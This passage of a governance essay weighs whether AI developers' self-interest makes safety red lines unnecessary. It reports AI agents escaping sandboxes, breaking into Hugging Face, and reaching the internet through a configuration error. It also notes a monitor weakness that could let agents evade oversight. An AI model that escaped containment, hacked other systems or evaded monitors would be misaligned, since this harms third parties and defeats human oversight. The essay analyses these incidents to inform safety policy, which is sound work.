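OpenAI has since been more willing to stop work. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it resumed on 28 August. It delayed its next major model, Astra, and began releasing it on 3 September.

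OpenAI spoke of the "great cost" of these measures, and experts estimated that it had used $4 million to $15 million of computing power just to investigate the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the delay to new models. The delay was probably the larger expense, but nobody outside the company can put a figure on it.

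The August pause is evidence both for and against relying on a developer's self-interest. OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work that it could not make safe, and it says the pause kept that promise. No law required the pause, and it came before Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-in, though the company could have anticipated legal trouble. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had harmed another company, and it continued smaller training runs, other research and product work.

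Part of the delay looks more like an attempt to prevent future harm. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of Astra's capabilities as well as the break-in.

The second pause came sooner after the first sign of trouble. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident but still stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In June staff had let a test continue after finding agents loose in the network. By September the company had plainly learned something from Hugging Face, and it stopped its most valuable work over what may have been a smaller lapse.

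During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had already spent part of August strengthening those environments, and had resumed training believing they were good enough. However, the company says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

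METR and Redwood Research were more worried about the monitors. On 22 October they said a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

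### Amodei's call to slow down together

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match it.

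The step Anthropic took alone, letting evaluators in, slows it down least, since a company can do that and go on training at full speed. Amodei's proposal treats the pace of development as something companies have to change together. One would expect this from a developer that felt strong competitive pressure and thought the danger was real.

Amodei's call for an agreement to slow down could also be self-interested, because such an agreement can make it harder for others to catch up with a company already near the front. He could sincerely fear the technology and still benefit, so we cannot infer from his call how much Anthropic would give up if its rivals refused.

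OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop for a week or two without any agreement, but they were too short to show whether OpenAI would keep waiting while a rival took its customers. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If it is right, a developer that pauses for long may lose its lead without preventing the dangerous capability from becoming available.

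### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September sets out four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and to make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these terms in full.

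The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding. It says turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense. None of the steps specifies when a company must stop training a model or withhold it from the public. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it to its board, decide it had dealt with the matter and carry on without breaching the accord.

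Supporters thought a voluntary promise was worth having. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

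Critics focused on the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the document does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what would make an assessor independent. A developer could hire a firm that had helped to design its safeguards, or keep the biggest risks out of the assessment, and still receive a favourable report. Desai's objection is sound, although she runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards.

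Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, objected to the whole approach, arguing that no other industry offers products with so much potential for harm without specific safety tests, according to HeadTopics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate in White House Agreement Under Trump*. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises a related criticism, that the American government will depend on the companies' own assurances until it can assess advanced models itself.

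### What existed by December

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it, and two months later much of the promised system was still only planned. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

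OpenAI had moved faster on outside evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They are to study questions including whether its models might secretly work against the company and whether its monitoring would detect this. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

People disagree about why OpenAI signed the agreements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argues that political pressure did force the company to act, and notes that the announcement followed California's lawsuit. Both could be partly right, since a company may fear a court or an angry public without an order from either.

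thezvi also complains that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction could matter a good deal, because an outsider might first hear from an employee about something like the sightings in May.

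The board committees face a different difficulty because directors have to withstand pressure from powerful people. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a matter unrelated to AI safety. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the board said it did not intend to bring him back, then reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The episode casts some doubt on the board's independence, though it does not show how the board would treat a safety warning.

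Congress may replace some of these promises with law. Democrats won both houses in November, and they and allied groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further by letting the government halt the deployment of any model that poses a catastrophic risk.

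## How far the cases carry over to AI developers

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show what a developer does when caution would mean losing its place in the industry. The older disasters can help answer that only if AI companies resemble the earlier firms in the ways that mattered. AI companies look safer in some ways. Their leaders talk openly about catastrophe, which few bankers did in 2006, and the worst accident would kill them along with everyone else. But the companies also compete more fiercely than most of the earlier firms did, and they have no history of deadly accidents to learn from.

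### Seeing the danger

The heads of the AI companies already know that their product might be dangerous. Trout collects some of their statements. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". These people do not have the simplest form of disaster myopia, which is forgetting that a disaster can happen.

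People can know that a technology is dangerous and still not notice that a particular system is about to fail. BP's engineers knew that wells blow out, but didn't realize that theirs was about to. OpenAI built sandboxes because it knew that agents might go where they shouldn't, yet in June 2026 its staff let a test continue after finding that agents had escaped into the company's network.

Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness of a risk does not protect a company whose structure hides it. They take four mechanisms from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters and look for each of them in AI development. One is pressure to produce. A safety test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle, so the people who want to wait have to justify the delay. Another is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its tests and is released without disaster, that seems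 to confirm that both the model and the tests were sound. But the next model is more capable, so the earlier success is weak evidence that it will be safe too.

Barkett and colleagues also expect structural secrecy, because safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups. A worrying result may end up in a report without reaching anyone who can delay the release. Finally, they think independent oversight is weak. The companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft. Outsiders find it hard to check the companies' work because most of the expertise comes from building the systems.

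They claim that each of the older disasters involved only one of these mechanisms, while AI has them all together. This overstates the difference, since Boeing combined schedule pressure, test results that led to no action and a regulator that relied on the company's staff. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of false assurance, though it is a better example of structural secrecy.

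Their evidence is mostly public resignations by safety researchers, changes to the companies' safety policies, and the gap between how models do in tests and how safe they are in use. They admit that we would see the same things if the companies were learning under difficult conditions, and that conclusive evidence of drift only appears after a disaster. They suggest that comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy could help earlier. The rules should change after new safety findings if the company is learning, and loosen after a rival's advance if it is drifting. Nobody seems to have done this systematically yet. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers some support for learning, since the company stopped work more readily in September than in June.

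Barkett and colleagues concede that AI researchers know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The large AI companies employ safety teams, and researchers have published widely on how AI systems might go wrong. But NASA's engineers could take an O-ring out of a used booster and measure how much of it had burned away. Nobody can inspect an AI model so directly, and strange behaviour may be a warning or may be normal for such a system.

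Airlines learned much from crashes, and the nuclear utilities founded INPO only after a reactor had melted down. AI developers have had only a few years with their technology. If the first AI catastrophe were bad enough, they might not be able to learn from it, either because society could not recover or because nobody could work out what had gone wrong.

Competition also tends to favor companies that underestimate risk. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. Trout expects something similar in AI, where the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. Frequent small accidents would soon correct that company's estimate, but catastrophes are too rare to do so.

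The danger grows with the number of developers, even if all of them care only about the public good. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five companies each decide independently whether a fatal experiment is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 percent.

### Dying with everyone else

An AI executive who caused human extinction would die too, so he would lose as much as anyone. But even if he judged the danger far better than Stockton Rush judged the danger of diving in the Titan submersible, he would not try to reduce it to zero.

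Let V be the value he puts on his own life. Suppose that success, meaning the money, the fame and the satisfaction of having built the system, is worth one ninth of that to him. If the system has a probability p of killing everyone, he gains V/9 with probability 1 − p and loses V with probability p. A purely self-interested executive goes ahead whenever

(1 − p) × V/9 > p × V,

which is true for any risk below 10 percent. At 9 percent he is still acting in his own interest, while the expected toll in a world of eight billion people is 720 million deaths. The others bear this risk without anyone having asked them.

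He need not be especially greedy or reckless to accept some risk. If success were worth only one ninety-ninth as much to him as his life, he would still accept any risk below 1 percent, or up to 80 million expected deaths. He would refuse every risk only if success were worth nothing to him.

He might reply that everyone else would also gain from success. Altman has predicted that AI will fix the climate and discover all of physics, and many people might accept some risk for that. But they might also prefer to wait ten years until the risk was lower, whereas if a company waits, someone else may succeed first.

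A rival raises the threshold. Suppose the executive believes that if he refuses to build the system, a competitor will build it anyway, with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Refusing then leaves him with a 20 percent chance of dying and no reward, so he does better by building the system himself at any risk below 28 percent. It would therefore be in his interest to replace his rival's 20 percent risk with a 27 percent risk of his own. If he knew that the rival had stopped, his threshold would drop back to 10 percent.

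These figures are invented. We can't infer from Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent what risk he would accept from an Anthropic model, because he was guessing about the technology as a whole. But someone can evidently put the danger that high and keep building, perhaps because they believe others would be less careful.

In most disasters short of extinction, the executives would survive and the government might bear part of the cost. Trout thinks politicians increasingly regard AI as vital to the economy and national security, so they may rescue a developer as they rescued Citigroup. Help could also come as cheap loans, government contracts or free emergency services. But a disaster could also provoke harsh new regulation, as Three Mile Island did, and a developer that expects this has less reason to count on a rescue.

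### How much a developer can lose

Trout tested whether developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay for $20 billion of harm, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic could survive only if investors stayed confident and supplied more money.

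Both have become much more valuable since. Trout used a figure of about $60 billion for Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus later described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Even with the older figures, he was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets was not the main problem. He doubted that Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law required their companies to keep $20 billion in cash.

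But the $20 billion figure measures what insurers can pay, and an AI disaster could cost far more. Macondo cost BP about $65 billion. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and a developer worth $2 trillion could lower its probability by a tenth of a percentage point for $3 billion. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $2 billion to the developer, so the developer would not spend the $3 billion. Trout's conclusion is convincing for accidents of the size he considered, but even the largest developers may be judgment-proof for the catastrophes that people want red lines to prevent.

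Many other harms would not threaten the developer. Kroll and colleagues refuse to treat AI as a disaster in itself and think that talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from how harm arises in real ones. One of their examples is a program that chose which American patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill a patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been trying to avoid bias.

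If Kroll and colleagues are right to concentrate on such cases, the argument from survival is even weaker, because a company can keep selling a program like this for years. But they may be too dismissive of larger dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were real systems, and they caused harm in the way Kroll and colleagues describe, through an interaction of software, people and incentives.

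### Falling behind

In his main argument, about competition between developers, Trout separates faults that hurt customers from accidents that hurt everyone else. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and a developer that fixes the problem can win business from its rivals. Competition therefore makes companies more careful about common faults. But customers cannot see whether a company has lowered the chance of a rare catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and few would pay more for the lower risk if they could.

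For an AI developer, falling behind competitors is a much more immediate danger than causing a catastrophe. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue, so it depended on investors who expected fast growth. A start-up that disappoints its investors may have to close or sell itself to a buyer willing to grow faster. Its managers can reasonably fear that more than a catastrophe that may never happen. As in the survival model, they then have a reason to spend less on preventing the catastrophe because they want to keep the company in business.

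Another drawback of safety research is that it helps rivals. A developer might spend $100 million to find a better way of controlling its agents. If it publishes the method, its competitors get it for nothing. If it keeps the method secret, its competitors' systems stay more dangerous, and an accident at one of those companies could turn the public against the whole industry.

Trout supports this with press reports of developers that rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent said safety research should have a higher priority. These facts make it plausible that developers neglect rare catastrophes, but they do not show how much each company spends to prevent them.

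Among the earlier cases, only the banks and Boeing faced competition at all comparable to that between AI developers, and neither thought the winner would decide humanity's future. Some AI leaders seem to believe this about AI. The belief should make them more careful, but it also makes losing to a careless rival seem intolerable.

### Markets, courts and auditors

People who oppose new rules can point to other pressures on companies besides the wish to survive. Customers avoid faulty products, courts award damages and auditors check companies' claims. Together these might work better than a regulator that knows less than the companies it regulates, as the FAA knew less than Boeing about the 737 MAX.

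In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give the legal version of this argument. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which may be more than what is customary. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court could decide that a reasonable AI developer would have followed a published safety standard, even a voluntary one. Kierans and colleagues add that careful records can help a responsible company defend itself and buy insurance more easily.

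In practice, according to Trout, courts mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry, so a developer that skips a certain test may not look negligent if no other developer runs it. An insurer that covers all the developers might prefer to keep standards low, since a higher standard would make its customers easier to sue. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping damages for developers that adopt certified safety practices. The cap may persuade companies to adopt those practices, but it also reduces what they would lose in an accident, which could weaken the incentive that strict liability creates.

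Damages can deter a developer only if, after a disaster, the developer would still exist to pay them and someone would be left to sue. Ordinary insurance does not solve this problem, because policies almost always exclude acts of war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible when both have the same cause, such as losing control of an AI agent.

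Voluntary audits have the weaknesses that critics found in the White House accord, which lets a company choose its own auditor. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not need the developer's permission or money and who can publish what they find. They point to the NTSB, which investigates air accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines. They also say the 737 MAX shows that self-regulation is insufficient, however well-intentioned. One case cannot prove that, and INPO is a partial counterexample, though a regulator backed it.

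### An INPO or a mutual insurer for AI

Trout proposes to copy the nuclear utilities before an AI disaster happens. The law would require the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes for at least $2 billion each. A developer could not meet this requirement by setting up its own insurer, because a subsidiary would do what its parent company told it to.

The government would encourage the developers to form a jointly owned mutual insurer, like the nuclear utilities' NEIL. If the developers could not agree, the government would make ordinary insurers provide the cover jointly at a higher price. Engineers on loan from the members could inspect other members' work, as they do at INPO. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no company would fund alone.

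Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and that many would refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but the price alone would hardly change its behaviour. If good safety practices earned a 25 percent discount, the developer would save $30 million to $50 million a year, which is what OpenAI spent on research every two to four days in 2024. Insurers could influence a developer mainly by refusing cover, and only if the law then stopped the company from training its models.

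Trout says insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even when they are unsure how likely it is, but do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. Other scholars doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout answers that insurers could still insist on particular precautions and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund his research.

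Insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose owner already had liability cover from an insurer that specialised in nuclear plants. Sharing a reputation can also make companies secretive. When the owner sued the reactor's manufacturer after the accident, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear utilities then pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. A mutual insurer for AI developers might similarly decide that its members were better off if the public did not hear about a near miss.

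AI developers share some of the circumstances that helped INPO. Few companies work at the frontier, they build similar systems, and a disaster at one could make the public distrust them all. But the utilities barely competed with each other, whereas an AI developer that tells its rivals how its agents escaped may also reveal how it trains its agents. An American mutual would leave out Chinese developers, and the United States has no AI regulator that can shut down a developer as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

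A mutual backed by such a regulator would probably make developers more careful. Without that backing, it would resemble the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of developers that Trout thinks is very far from being able to do INPO's job.

### What red lines would have to do

The cases are evidence against the argument that red lines are redundant. Firms with much to lose have repeatedly failed to take cheap precautions, and AI developers do not clearly meet any of the four conditions better than those firms did, except that their leaders would die in the worst disasters. The cases do not show that any particular red line would work. They also do not show that a red line has to be international, since national regulators oversaw most of these industries. The reason for an international agreement is that a single careless developer in any country could cause an AI disaster that spreads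 across borders.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has many ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which successful nuclear policies would not work for AI. For example, inspectors can look for uranium, but they cannot easily tell from outside a data centre what is being trained there.

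A red line also has to forbid something that people can notice in time. The White House accord already asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into other systems. Such a rule would not by itself have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until nine days after it began. A useful line would apply earlier, for example by forbidding a company to continue a test once agents have left their sandbox. OpenAI's staff knew that this had happened in June.

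When the evidence is unclear, the rule should require work to stop. The FAA and NASA's managers instead asked for proof of danger before stopping a flight. Barkett and colleagues would reverse this for AI by requiring a developer to have positive evidence of safety before each wider release. The person who can halt a release should not answer to the person who wants to ship it. These rules would sometimes delay a harmless model, which would be bad for anyone the model would have helped.

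Employees also need a way to send warnings outside the company, which Bert Dunn did not have when he wrote his memo at Babcock & Wilcox. In American aviation, people can report safety problems anonymously and without blame, and Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. Whoever receives the reports must be able to act on them. If no one can enforce a red line, a developer could argue about it for years, as Philadelphia Electric did with INPO.

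The rule would have to bind governments as well as companies, since the Soviet state built and ran Chernobyl without any competitors. Governments will be hard to persuade if a red line seems to preserve a rival's lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A shared interest in survival helped produce that treaty, but it still relies on inspectors.

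The same interest in survival could make a red line for AI easier to enforce. Suppose every rival of the executive who values success at one ninth of his life has stopped, and crossing the line would give him a 5 percent chance of dying with everyone else. He would still cross it if nobody was checking, because 5 percent is below the highest risk he would accept, but the risk of death cancels half of what success is worth to him. If inspectors had an even chance of catching him before he finished, a penalty slightly larger than half the value of success would deter him. If the forbidden act put him in no danger, as when a company sells a government tools for watching its citizens, the penalty would have to exceed the full value of success for the same chance of being caught to deter him.
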